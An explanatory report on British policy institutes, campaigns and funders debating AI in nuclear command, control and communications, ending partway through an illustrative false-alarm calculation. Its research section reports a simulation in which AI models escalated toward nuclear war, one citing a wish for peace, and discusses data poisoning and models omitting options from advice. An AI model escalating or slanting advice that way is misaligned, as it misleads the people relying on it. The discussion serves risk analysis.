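# British NGOs and civil society in the debate on AI, nuclear weapons and strategic stability

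## What is the argument about AI and nuclear weapons in Britain?

Britain is one of the five states that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states, and its armed forces are rapidly buying artificial intelligence (AI). Policy institutes, disarmament campaigns and groups that monitor military technology argue with ministers, and with one another, about the consequences of combining AI with nuclear weapons. They disagree about how much a computer should do before a human decides whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and about whether AI will help one state find and destroy another's nuclear forces. Almost none of them want a computer to carry out the launch itself. Some also want Britain to give up its nuclear weapons, and they see safer software as a partial solution at best.

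### The British nuclear force

Britain can deliver its own nuclear weapons only from its four Vanguard-class submarines, which are armed with Trident II D5 missiles. One is always on patrol while the others stand by, train or undergo maintenance, and the Royal Navy has kept up continuous patrols since April 1969. *Arsenal and Missile Types*, by the American non-profit NTI, puts the stockpile at about 225 warheads, about 120 of them ready for use. In 2021 ministers announced that they would raise the stockpile ceiling to 260.

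Only the Prime Minister can authorise the use of Britain's nuclear weapons, even as part of a NATO response, according to the UK government's *UK Nuclear Deterrence Policy Booklet*. Ministers say they would consider using them only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of NATO allies. In *The UK's nuclear deterrent* (2025), a guide for parliamentarians, the government describes its policy as deliberate ambiguity about when, how and on what scale it might use them. The same guide gives some idea of how little communication passes between a submarine and the shore. Submariners can receive one very short message a week from their families, and they cannot reply.

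Britain plans to take on a second nuclear role. In June 2025 the government announced that it would buy at least 12 F-35A fighter jets, base them at RAF Marham in Norfolk and commit them to NATO's nuclear mission. British pilots would fly them, but the bombs would be American and stay under American control. The Royal Air Force retired its last nuclear bomb in 1998. It expects the first of the new aircraft in the early 2030s, according to Jennings (2026) in *Farnborough 2026*, and the government confirmed the purchase in *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026). As of July 2026 officials were still working out the size of the fleet and its refuelling needs, according to Aviation Week's *UK Still Exploring Requirements For Nuclear F-35A Mission*.

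The jets complicate the AI question because they add a second chain of command. A promise by British ministers about British weapons does not clearly cover an American bomb carried by a British jet.

### Two terms

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the sensors, links, people and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Its scope varies by country. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese writers mostly use the term for the software that runs command systems, while the American definition covers everything from situational awareness to force management.

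Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for more weapons. Su and colleagues separate the first part, crisis stability, from the second, arms race stability. The distinction is useful because a new way of tracking submarines might frighten a rival into building more missiles even if it is never used in a crisis.

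### How AI can affect nuclear risk

Computers have been part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) since the Cold War. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) describes early-warning systems that follow rules written by their developers. These systems use data from satellites and ground sensors to identify a missile launch and work out its path, then pass the result to human operators to check. Similar software helps to transmit launch orders and target missiles. Newer systems might use machine learning, in which a program learns statistical patterns from large amounts of data instead of following written rules. Within NC3, it might be used for early warning, intelligence analysis, targeting, or advising leaders on their options.

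AI is attractive because a program that detects an attack sooner gives a leader longer to think, but it may also report an attack that isn't happening. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, adds that a rule-based system gives the same answer every time for reasons that people can retrace, whereas a neural network (the usual form of machine learning today) may not give the same answer twice, and nobody can easily explain how it reached its answer.

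AI can also change nuclear risk without being used in NC3, by improving conventional weapons and sensors. Deterrence rests on a state's ability to hit back after an attack, which strategists call a second strike. Countries protect that ability by making their weapons hard to find, for example by putting missiles on submarines or trucks. Programs that analyse large amounts of sonar or satellite data could make those weapons easier to find. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, which warned that AI, quantum computing and better sensors threatened US missile submarines. The report also argued for new land-based mobile missiles, so its author had a reason to stress the danger to submarines. Chinese researchers report a similar worry, that American technology will become able to track Chinese and Russian mobile launchers.

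Britain has no nuclear delivery system of its own other than its submarines, and may have only one of them at sea. It is also investing in ways to find other countries' submarines. The Defence Investment Plan sets aside £20 million for AI to handle the large volumes of data from underwater surveillance, and £540 million for anti-submarine equipment that includes sensors, AI and torpedoes. Atlantic Bastion, the navy's scheme for securing the North Atlantic against Russian submarines, will combine warships and patrol aircraft with autonomous vessels. Sensors good enough to find a Russian attack submarine may well help to find one that carries nuclear missiles, and Russian planners are likely to notice that, whatever Britain intends.

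The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a recent example of how conventional weapons can create nuclear risks. India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which Su and colleagues describe as having AI-based guidance and target recognition, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The time was short mainly because the missile was fast and the distance small, and AI contributed little. Still, such an experience gives a government a strong motive to automate its warning systems.

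Cyber attack belongs in the same category. An attacker with no nuclear weapons could use AI-enabled tools against another state's NC3, or secretly corrupt the data used to train a warning system. A state that fears losing its second-strike capability may plan to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack, before the first warhead lands. That plan depends heavily on early warning, so submarine-hunting drones can create pressure for faster machines inside NC3.

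Finally, false information made with AI could mislead leaders during a crisis. A convincing fake video might show a foreign president ordering mobilisation, or a large number of invented reports might describe an explosion at a naval base. This could happen even if no military adopted AI, and a rule about software in NC3 would not prevent it.

Published evidence on this last route is thin. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) warns about deepfakes, meaning realistic fabricated video or audio, but in the context of democratic processes. It separately discusses misunderstanding between armed forces, and notes that in a crisis it might be crucial to know whether a system on the other side is using AI. The scenario of a prime minister misled by a forgery is a short extrapolation from these concerns and should not be presented as something already observed.

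### A machine that advises

Governments mostly agree that a computer should not be able to launch nuclear weapons by itself. Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper on responsible nuclear practice to an NPT conference in 2022, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden stressed human control over nuclear decisions when they met in 2024, and British ministers have pledged to keep "human political control" of the country's weapons however they use AI. According to Su and colleagues, though, states have not yet defined which actions must be left to a human. Most of the British argument is about this undefined human role, and whether a person advised by AI is in a position to question the advice.

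With a "human in the loop", a machine may advise or prepare an action, but a person must approve it. One example of this working came in September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought five was an oddly small number for a nuclear attack and knew that the system was new, so he judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. As Messmer recounts, the system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles.

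Petrov had grounds for doubt and was willing to act on them. An operator who has seen a program be right a thousand times may have neither the grounds nor the willingness. Researchers call this habit of deferring to the machine automation bias. Messmer points out that the American Patriot air-defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 with human operators in the loop. The Patriot case comes from conventional war and Petrov's from an older kind of computing, so neither shows how often a modern system would fail in a nuclear crisis. Together, though, they make it hard to believe that final human approval is enough of a safeguard by itself.

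Broad statements about keeping humans in charge of AI do not settle this point. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament's Liaison Committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) shows that he was talking about advanced AI in general, especially systems that could improve themselves without human direction, and it does not mention nuclear weapons.

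### Autonomous weapons are a different debate

Newspapers and politicians often confuse the debate about AI and nuclear weapons with the one about "killer robots", or autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. People who use these terms usually mean something like a drone with conventional explosives. AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) might instead be a program that ranks satellite images and never fires at anything. A ban on autonomous weapons could fail to cover that program, and a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch would not restrict the drone.

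Autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) have separate campaigns and diplomatic forums. States discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and in 2022 the Ministry of Defence called those talks central to its efforts on international norms. AI in NC3 comes up at NPT conferences and in talks among the five recognised nuclear powers. Some meetings cover both subjects. At the 2024 Summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, Britain endorsed a document on military AI that included a point about human control in nuclear decisions.

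Diplomats worked out much of their language about human control while discussing autonomous weapons, and Su and colleagues report that states still disagree about applying it to nuclear systems. Some hardware is relevant to both debates. An uncrewed vessel that could attack a submarine without further orders would be an autonomous weapon, and if the submarine carried nuclear missiles, the vessel would also threaten a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

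### What outsiders cannot know

SIPRI describes public information on plans to bring AI into nuclear systems as severely limited, and draws inferences from what states do elsewhere in defence. Writers outside government can learn little about Britain this way. In the Defence Investment Plan, the government breaks down its nuclear spending into submarines, warheads, fuels and skills, with no separate line for command and communications, and warns that the breakdown is incomplete. It also leaves some highly sensitive capabilities out of the plan, though it promises to brief bodies such as the National Audit Office, which audits public spending. The plan does mention Project FRONTIER, a £100 million effort that supplies decision-support software across defence at every level of classification, but readers cannot tell from this whether any of that software is used in nuclear work.

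Outsiders cannot check whether machine learning already helps to assess warnings before they reach the Prime Minister, how the Prime Minister would learn that it had been used, or how many minutes would be left for questions. Critics cannot show that a dangerous system exists, and ministers ask the public to trust their assurances. Much of what British groups publish is therefore about what could go wrong, and many of their requests are for disclosure.

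### Three kinds of organisation

A policy institute employs or commissions specialists to write analysis for people in government, and its standing depends on their expertise. It need not oppose nuclear weapons. *The UK purchase of F35As increases reliance on US systems* (2025), from the London institute Chatham House, argued that the new jets would not improve British deterrence and would come at the expense of other systems the country urgently needed. Policy Exchange, another London institute, describes itself as an independent, non-partisan educational charity. It published Wyn Bowen's *The UK's return to 'the sub-strategic nuclear game'*, which argues that Britain should build a second nuclear system of its own. Bowen is a professor at King's College London and a fellow of the Atomic Weapons Establishment, where Britain makes its warheads. Institutes often have such close ties to the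 state, which help them get a hearing but also give readers reason to ask whose assumptions they share.

A membership campaign starts with a position and recruits people to support it. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, the best known in Britain, wants the country to give up its nuclear weapons. Its supporters pay subscriptions, march and write to their members of Parliament, and its influence comes more from their numbers and persistence than from technical knowledge of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

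Monitoring groups track contracts, official papers and reports of harm, and publish what they find for journalists, parliamentarians and other campaigners. Action on Armed Violence, a London charity that has long monitored explosive weapons, has recently turned to military AI as well. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, Overton (2026) argues that secrecy, dependence on private contractors and weak safeguards put human control of British military AI in doubt.

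## Which British groups work on it, and who funds them?

No British organisation works only on AI and nuclear weapons. The European Leadership Network (ELN), a London charity whose members include former ministers, diplomats and military officers, comes closest, because it has run a funded programme on the subject for several years. The British American Security Information Council (BASIC) has begun to do more work on it. For nearly all the other groups, the subject is secondary to their older work on issues such as Trident, drones or the laws of war.

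*UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Saltini, 2023), a review of the British literature for ELN, found that a small group of experts dominated discussion of AI in nuclear weapons, while public debate about autonomous weapons was much livelier. The review named King's College London's Centre for Science and Security Studies, Chatham House and ELN itself as active, along with James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen, who wrote *AI and the Bomb*, but did not list CND. Saltini has since left for an American institute, which matters in a field with so few specialists.

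### The policy institutes

The European Leadership Network (ELN) was founded in 2011 as a company and registered as a charity in June 2024. Its *About* page traces its origins to Barack Obama's 2009 speech in Prague on nuclear disarmament and describes a network of more than 450 "past, present and future European leaders", with staff in London and Berlin. ELN had 15 employees and an income of £1.27 million in the year to February 2025, according to its entry with the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales.

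ELN mainly offers access. Kersley (2025), in *The power of diverse networks*, counted 51 events and 46 publications between June 2024 and February 2025. The newsletter had 5,108 subscribers, a respectable number for an organisation that wants to reach officials. People who joined the network in those months included a policy officer in the French Prime Minister's office and a political adviser at the French Ministry of Armed Forces.

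Two of ELN's projects involve AI. One promotes fail-safe reviews, in which a government examines its own nuclear weapons and procedures for ways they might go wrong. ELN discussed these reviews in London and Paris at track 1.5 meetings, which bring together serving officials and outside experts, and then presented the idea to a small group of members of the House of Lords. The other project studies how new technologies, including AI, could combine to cause problems in NC3. ELN produced a self-assessment framework for governments and two prototype digital tools that simulate nuclear escalation, and showed the tools to British parliamentarians. Kersley names only Dutch and American officials as having praised the framework.

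BASIC, founded in 1987, is also a charity. It brings together diplomats, officials and academics who disagree, and trains younger specialists through its Emerging Voices Network. In September 2025 it ran a workshop on the NPT with the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), Britain's foreign ministry. Judging by its recent publications, AI is a smaller priority for BASIC. They include a new project on responsible military use of AI, but much more on the NPT and the 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan.

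Chatham House (founded in 1920) and the Royal United Services Institute, or RUSI (1831), are older and much bigger. Both are charities with royal charters and cover most of international security, so nuclear AI is one topic among dozens. Chatham House publishes for ministers, diplomats, business and the press. RUSI is closer to the armed forces and also runs a network for people starting careers in nuclear policy.

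The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk has been part of the University of Cambridge since 2012. Its researchers study threats that could end or permanently damage human civilisation, including AI and nuclear war. The combination of the two therefore falls within its remit, but most of its work on AI concerns other dangers.

### The campaigns and the monitors

CND has campaigned against British nuclear weapons since 1958. At its height in the 1980s it had roughly 100,000 national members, and it has far fewer today. CND has views on AI but puts its effort into other subjects. The briefings it features on its website cover the cost of Trident, the F-35A purchase, radiation, nuclear power, Iran, and the flights that carry nuclear materials between Britain and the United States, and none is about AI.

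The United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK), which dates from 1945, has members and local branches and promotes British support for the UN. It began working on military AI through the campaign against killer robots. British Pugwash is the national branch of an international movement of scientists that has brought together experts from rival states since 1957. The international movement's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* describes a one-day meeting in July 2026 of 20 specialists from computing, physics, law, geopolitics and industry. Pugwash said the resulting report was not a consensus statement.

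The Nuclear Education Trust is a much smaller body that publishes reports and sends them to politicians. In *N.E.T. REPORT LAUNCHED*, Barwick (2025) announced the trust's latest report, *Stepping Back from the Brink* by the researcher Tim Street, and a plan to send it to every MP and the relevant ministers.

The professional bodies Medact, for health workers, and Scientists for Global Responsibility both took their present form in 1992, when Cold War anti-nuclear groups merged with others. Each now divides its effort among several causes, including climate change.

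Drone Wars UK, founded in 2010, investigates British military drones and their software. Article 36, founded in 2011, is named after a treaty provision that obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. It mainly lobbies diplomats, and it helped to popularise the phrase "meaningful human control" in talks on autonomous weapons. Action on Armed Violence (AOAV) grew out of a campaign against landmines. All three came to AI through work on conventional weapons, so nuclear weapons are a peripheral part of their work.

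| Group | Founded | Legal form | Main method and audience | AI and nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELN | 2011 | Charity | Private meetings and reports for officials | A main programme |
| BASIC | 1987 | Charity | Dialogue and reports for diplomats | A growing secondary subject |
| Chatham House | 1920 | Charity with royal charter | Analysis for government, business and press | Occasional |
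| RUSI | 1831 | Charity with royal charter | Analysis for the military and officials | Occasional |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 2012 | University centre | Academic research | One of many risks |
| CND | 1958 | Membership campaign, not a charity | Protest, briefings and lobbying of MPs | In passing |
| UNA-UK | 1945 | Charity with members | Advocacy to government and the public | Mostly through killer robots |
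| Nuclear Education Trust | – | Trust | Reports for MPs | In passing |
| British Pugwash | 1957 (world movement) | Scientists' society | Expert discussion | Occasional |
| Drone Wars UK | 2010 | Non-profit group | Investigation for press and campaigners | Through military AI |
| Article 36 | 2011 | Non-profit group | Legal and policy work for diplomats | Through autonomous weapons |
| AOAV | 1990s, as a landmine campaign | Charity | Data and investigation for press and policymakers | Through military AI |
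| Medact | 1992 | Charity with members | Advocacy by health workers | In passing |
| Scientists for Global Responsibility | 1992 | Membership body | Research and advocacy by scientists | In passing |

### The same people in several places

Lord Browne of Ladyton, Labour's Defence Secretary from 2006 to 2008, has ties to several of these groups. He chairs the European Leadership Network (ELN) and, according to its website, is vice chair of NTI, an American non-profit that helps fund ELN's fail-safe work. BASIC quotes his praise on its website. Barwick reported that Browne and Jane Kinninmont, whom Kersley thanks as a contributor to ELN's impact report, had endorsed the Nuclear Education Trust's report. ELN published a blog post to coincide with the launch.

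Other people have moved between these groups or joined them from government. ELN's trustees include Sir Malcolm Rifkind, a former Conservative Defence Secretary, and Karin von Hippel, a former head of RUSI who joined the board in February 2026. Marion Messmer, who wrote Chatham House's article on AI and nuclear command, is a former co-director of BASIC. Lord Rees, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, has publicly endorsed BASIC. In October 2025 ELN and BASIC appeared together at the House of Lords with four of the Elders, a group of retired world leaders that Nelson Mandela founded.

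These ties make cooperation easy, but they also make support for an idea look broader than it is. A peer who hears about nuclear risk from ELN, BASIC and the Nuclear Education Trust in the same autumn may be hearing from a single circle of people. The institutes overlap much less with the groups that investigate drones and military contracts.

### Where the money comes from

Foreign governments and American foundations pay for most of the institutes' work on nuclear AI. The US State Department's arms control bureau supported the European Leadership Network's (ELN) 2023 project on the subject, paying for separate reviews of Chinese, French, Russian and British thinking and for a general report, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini 2023). ELN acknowledges the bureau's support but does not state the sum. That funding has ended, and ELN now names the bureau as a past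 funder in its *Current Funders* list. The German foreign ministry has supported the later work on nuclear command, control and communications.

The current list has nine funders. Three are government ministries: the German and Norwegian foreign ministries and the FCDO. The British government therefore helps fund an organisation that tries to influence it. The other six are private: NTI, Longview Philanthropy, Carnegie Corporation of New York, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, Open Society Foundations and the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, which has Quaker roots.

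Governments provide a large share of ELN's income, but sources differ on how much. The Charity Commission's entry lists £386,096 from three government grants, about 30% of the total. A chart in Kersley's report puts the government share at 55%. The report covers nine months and the Commission's figures cover a full year, which may explain part of the gap. The two may also count grants differently.

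Carnegie Corporation of New York is now the most important private funder. Its *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced seven grants, made in October 2025, for research on how new technologies affect nuclear risk. Two of them involve British groups. In one, the Arms Control Association, an American organisation, received $500,000 to develop safety recommendations for AI in nuclear operations, with the European Leadership Network (ELN) as a partner. This appears to be the project described on ELN's *Firebreaks* page, although that page lists the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab as a partner instead of the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, which Carnegie had named. ELN will help in the second phase, when the team will ask experts on other countries' nuclear forces whether proposals developed for the United States would work elsewhere.

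The Federation of American Scientists received another $500,000, with BASIC as its partner, to study whether new technologies endanger mobile launchers on land and at sea. The question is unusually relevant to Britain, whose deterrent depends on submarines. The $1 million from the two grants should not be added to the British total, because both went to American organisations and Carnegie did not announce how the money would be divided.

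BASIC's income was £984,390 in 2024, including £474,280 from government grants, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history British American Security Information Council*. BASIC's *Meet our Funders* lists the Canadian defence ministry, the Dutch, Norwegian and Swedish foreign ministries, the Joseph Rowntree and Polden-Puckham charitable trusts, and a network that promotes women in nuclear policy. Norway and the Rowntree trust also fund ELN.

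CND's subscriptions and donations are harder to trace because it is not a charity. The charity register lists BASIC's income but has no comparable figures for CND.

### Has the field shrunk?

In the early 2020s the nuclear field lost its biggest private donor, the Chicago-based MacArthur Foundation. The foundation gave $100 million to civil society work on nuclear weapons between 2015 and 2020, then a final $30 million over three years, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that grantees, asked about several programmes the foundation was closing, thought nuclear security faced the most acute problems because it had so few other donors.

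This affected ELN directly. The MacArthur Foundation's grants page, *European Leadership Network*, lists five awards between 2018 and 2022, worth $1,829,600 in total. Two of them, together worth $1.5 million, were for general operations, so ELN could spend them on whatever it needed, including rent and salaries. Such money is hard to replace, because a grant for a project on Russia, for example, doesn't pay for a researcher to spend six months reading about machine learning.

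Other donors have filled part of the gap. Carnegie Corporation of New York describes itself as the largest remaining philanthropic funder in the field, with more than $160 million in grants over four decades. The consortium it leads named AI as one of its interests in Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). Carnegie then announced awards to twenty organisations in *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026). These grants are still modest compared with what MacArthur used to spend.

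MacArthur's departure probably hurt the American groups most. Its clearest effect in Britain was that ELN lost flexible funding, but the British accounts don't show a collapse. BASIC's income more than tripled between 2020 and 2024, from £290,630 to £984,390, far faster than prices rose. Government grants supplied more than half of that growth, and their share of BASIC's income rose from about a third to nearly half. ELN's register entry has only one year of figures, too little to show a trend, but ELN ended that year with a surplus of £147,000.

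Carnegie's programme also gives groups a reason to take up AI. In the programme's 2025 competition, Carnegie asked specifically for work on space, AI, cyberspace and quantum technology. Institutes short of general funds have an incentive to connect their work to AI, and some of the recent growth in this subject may be due as much to that incentive as to any change in the danger.

### What the law allows

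In England and Wales a charity must have only charitable purposes, and changing the law or government policy does not count as one. A charity may still campaign, even for a change in the law, if the campaign serves its charitable purpose and does not become its only activity. It may not support a political party.

In *Southwood v Attorney General* (2000), the Court of Appeal refused charitable status to a trust that wanted to educate the public about militarism and disarmament. The judges concluded that its real purpose was political, because it set out to persuade people that disarmament was the way to peace, and a court could not decide whether that was true. A charity can teach people about nuclear weapons and promote peace in general terms, but its purpose can't be to get rid of Trident.

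ELN's governing document shows how an institute can work within this limit. One of ELN's purposes is to promote compliance with established international law under the NPT. Britain has already accepted that treaty, so ELN can press ministers to honour it without making a change in the law its purpose. The document also requires all of ELN's activities to be balanced and its trustees to protect its impartiality. An organisation that existed to make Britain join the TPNW, a treaty the government rejects, would find it much harder to stay within the limit.

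CND avoids these restrictions because it is not a charity, but this also means it cannot claim Gift Aid on subscriptions and gifts to the campaign. This tax relief adds 25p to each pound a taxpayer donates to a charity. Foundations that are charities can fund CND, but they must make sure it spends the grant on charitable work.

Under the Lobbying Act of 2014, consultants must register if they contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of paying clients, but an institute's own staff can speak for it without registering. The consultants' register therefore contains almost no information about ELN, BASIC or CND. Government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, but a private seminar with officials may not appear in any public record.

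A charity or campaign group must notify the Electoral Commission if it spends more than £10,000 in the year before a general election on public campaigning that people could reasonably regard as intended to influence how they vote. A leaflet comparing the parties on Trident could fall under this rule, but a technical paper on early-warning software almost certainly would not. Separately, the standard terms of British government grants forbid recipients to spend the money on paid lobbying of ministers or Parliament, which matters to ELN now that the FCDO funds it.

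### Does the money narrow what institutes say?

Ministries and foundations can narrow an institute's work without reviewing drafts, because they decide which questions to fund, and people who need another grant learn which proposals succeed. In its 2025 competition, Carnegie sought proposals on how technology affects deterrence, crises, and the chances of future arms control and disarmament agreements. An applicant who thought Britain should give up its nuclear weapons before addressing the software could perhaps have applied under the last heading, but someone who wanted to study safer command systems would have found it much easier to apply. Governments that have nuclear weapons, or are protected by an ally's, have even less reason to fund an argument that nobody should have them.

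The European Leadership Network developed its two prototype tools with Adarga, a British company that sells AI software to defence customers, and with an Australian university institute. Adarga knows how such software works, but it has an interest in showing that AI can help leaders in a crisis.

BASIC has responded directly to such doubts in a published statement, which its trustees approved in November 2024. BASIC promises to protect its independence whatever the source of its funds, disclose its donors and refuse money that would compromise it. It also says that it "receives no core funding or subsidy from governments". This is consistent with governments providing nearly half of its income, since they can fund particular projects instead of running costs. But the defence is weaker than it sounds, because a donor could shape the research by choosing which projects to fund. According to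 the statement, BASIC's experts speak for themselves and the organisation takes no corporate position on specific policies, a rule that would make it sound cautious whoever funded it.

Some of the work goes against what its donors might be expected to want. Saltini, writing with State Department funding, recommended that all five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States, stop integrating high-risk AI models into NC3 until they agree on a way to assess the dangers. The Rowntree trust is paying BASIC to investigate harms associated with Britain's nuclear arsenal. These cases count against the idea that donors simply buy conclusions. They are weaker evidence that donors don't influence the choice of subject, because outsiders cannot see the proposals that an institute decided not to write.

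Relying on members for funding also limits what a group can say. CND doesn't have to please a foreign ministry, but its members joined to get rid of British nuclear weapons, and many would object if it said that better software had made Trident acceptable.

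## What have policy researchers concluded about AI in nuclear command?

Most of the detailed British research on AI in nuclear command comes from a 2023 European Leadership Network (ELN) study and Alice Saltini, who ran it and wrote a follow-up brief in February 2025, after she had left the organisation. Chatham House, BASIC and the international Pugwash movement have added shorter pieces and related work. These authors broadly agree that someone who approves a decision at the end of a chain of software may have very little control over that decision. They agree less on what governments should do, and their proposals range from a halt on the riskiest models to better testing.

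### The 2023 project

The project compared thinking in the five recognised nuclear powers (the P5): Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. Experts outside government reviewed the literature of four of the countries, and ELN drew on published documents for the United States. The reviewers compared their findings at a first workshop. At a second, experts from all five countries, including people from the armed forces and private companies, played two tabletop exercises. These explored how a crisis might develop if one side believed the other had put AI into its NC3.

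This method captures what officials and experts write, which may differ from what their governments are building. The gap is widest for Russia. When Saltini listed each country's possible uses of AI, every Russian entry came from experts rather than official documents. British official papers mentioned AI for data analysis, planning and target detection, but only independent experts linked it to early warning or secure communications.

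Judging by open sources, none of the five wants to automate the whole nuclear decision. All of them see uses for AI in early warning, intelligence, advice to commanders and communications. They also worry that operators will trust corrupted data and that a rival will adopt advanced models first. Fear of falling behind could undo their caution, because it gives a government a reason to install software before anyone has shown that it works.

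The five countries differ over what a human in the loop would do. American, British and French officials had all publicly committed to human involvement by 2023. Chinese officials had not addressed AI in nuclear weapons specifically, so Saltini relied on scholars and some military officers, who expected AI to stay in a supporting role. Xi Jinping's statement with Joe Biden in November 2024 partly filled that gap. Russia had made no similar statement when Saltini returned to the subject in 2025, though Russian experts expected humans to keep making the decision.

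Nuclear doctrine also affects what each country wants from AI. China promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so AI would be most useful to it for detecting an attack and ensuring it could retaliate. Russian doctrine treats an attack on NC3 as a possible reason to use nuclear weapons, and Russian writers have discussed sending launch orders semi-automatically. French experts considered AI too immature for serious discussion and worried more about other countries relying on it. Saltini thought the most likely uses in Britain were decision support, early warning and communication with submarines on patrol. Some British experts had suggested that software could predict an enemy's actions and propose responses in real time, which would put AI much closer to a launch decision than sorting radar data would.

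In the project's tabletop exercises, many players went back to traditional systems during the crisis, even for analysing data. Players tended to trust the AI's advice when it matched what they already believed, and younger players seemed more willing to trust it in general. Players also wanted separate warning systems that did not all depend on the same data. Two exercises with invited experts cannot show how common these habits are among real commanders, but they suggest that people can trust AI both too much and too little in the same crisis.

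Saltini's main recommendation was a moratorium on putting high-risk AI models, especially large language models, into the parts of NC3 where a failure would do most harm. In ELN's summary, the moratorium would end once governments agreed on a framework for assessing the risks, but in the full report she wants it to last until models become "entirely interpretable" and developers have solved the technological risks. Diplomats could conceivably draft a framework in a few years, but nobody can promise a fully interpretable model, so a moratorium on the stricter terms might never end.

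Saltini asked the P5 to describe how they manage AI risks in their reports to NPT meetings, and to tell one another which developments they feared. She proposed a joint laboratory for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. For less risky models, she proposed official talks on human control and unofficial "track 2" talks between experts and former officials on technical questions such as testing. In a separate review of British thinking, she advised the British government to fund research into how models reach their answers and to train the people who would use the models.

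Saltini proposed identifying high-risk models by scoring both the technology and the job it would do. The technology score would cover how well people can understand a model, how well it performs across tasks, how it improves with more data and computing power, and how reliable it is. The job score would depend on how much the system could do without supervision and how serious a failure would be.

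| Impact of a failure | Saltini's examples |
|---|---|
| Low | Monitoring the health of systems, choosing communication paths, training |
| Moderate | Analysing sensor data, cyber defence, logistics |
| High | Suggesting actions in a crisis, spotting preparations for a launch, identifying targets |
| Very high | Retaliating without human involvement |

Saltini left the scoring to later work, which will be hard. For example, sensor analysis counts as moderate, yet a false warning of attack could easily begin there. An officer who suggests a response to the Prime Minister relies on sensor data from a few minutes earlier.

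### Why a human in the loop is not enough

*Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) focuses on the weaknesses of the models themselves. Saltini wrote this brief for a seminar of an EU-backed network of research institutes, and Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, put a question to ministers after reading it. The recommendations are her own, since the European Leadership Network as an institution "holds no formal policy positions".

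The brief identifies four weaknesses of advanced models. Each can survive the addition of a human who must approve the result.

A language model can invent a historical event, and a vision model can detect an object that isn't in the picture. Researchers call these confident errors hallucinations. Saltini explains that they can occur without any malfunction, because models always work by producing statistically likely answers. With no fault warning, an operator can't tell from the screen alone that a missile shown there isn't real. If the model fails to detect a real missile, the error is even harder for a person to catch.

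Their reasoning is also opaque, as Messmer noted of neural networks in general. A commander can ask a human analyst who reports an attack what they saw and what else might explain it, but can only accept or reject an opaque model's answer without examining the reasoning behind it. Saltini notes that some techniques make models easier to understand but reduce performance somewhat, so a military that wanted the best results would have a reason to choose the less transparent version.

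An attacker can exploit AI in ways that don't work against older software, for example by corrupting the data from which a model learns. A human supervisor doesn't necessarily help, because the attacker is deceiving the supervisor too. If the corrupted system supplies the map, the intelligence summary and the forecast, the supervisor may make a decision that is sensible given that information but wrong for the actual situation.

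Finally, a model's behaviour may not match what its developers or users want, which is known as misalignment. Saltini cites a 2024 simulation in which five AI models tended to escalate conflicts, and the output of one gave a wish for peace as the reason for its move towards nuclear war. She cautions that the researchers used the models without further training, and that developers could probably train them out of such behaviour in ordinary conditions. Their behaviour in unusual conditions would remain unpredictable. A misaligned model with no power to launch weapons could still do harm by leaving a sensible option out of its advice.

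According to Pugwash, participants in the 2026 Rome workshop on AI and nuclear weapons also thought that a person has only nominal control if AI selects the information, frames the options or leaves no time to think. For control to be meaningful, decision-makers must understand the system, be able to challenge it, and have an independent assessment and enough time and authority to say no. This is a demanding standard for governments, which SIPRI found do not yet share a definition of human control.

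None of these writers wants to remove humans from nuclear command. But Stanislav Petrov could doubt the Soviet alarm in 1983 because he had independent reasons to, so a government that promises to keep a human in the loop should be able to say where that person will get independent information.

### How often would an alarm be real?

An example shows why independent information matters so much. All of its figures are illustrative and describe no actual warning system.

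Suppose a system checks once an hour whether an attack is under way. The chance of a real attack in any given hour is one in a million, or about one attack every 114 years. The system catches 99% of real attacks. When there is no attack, it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, or roughly every 14 months.

Now imagine 100 million of these hourly checks. They would include 100 real attacks, of which the system would catch 99. They would also include about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore be real in 99 cases out of 10,099, or about 1% of the time. The same result follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives:

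P(attack given alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

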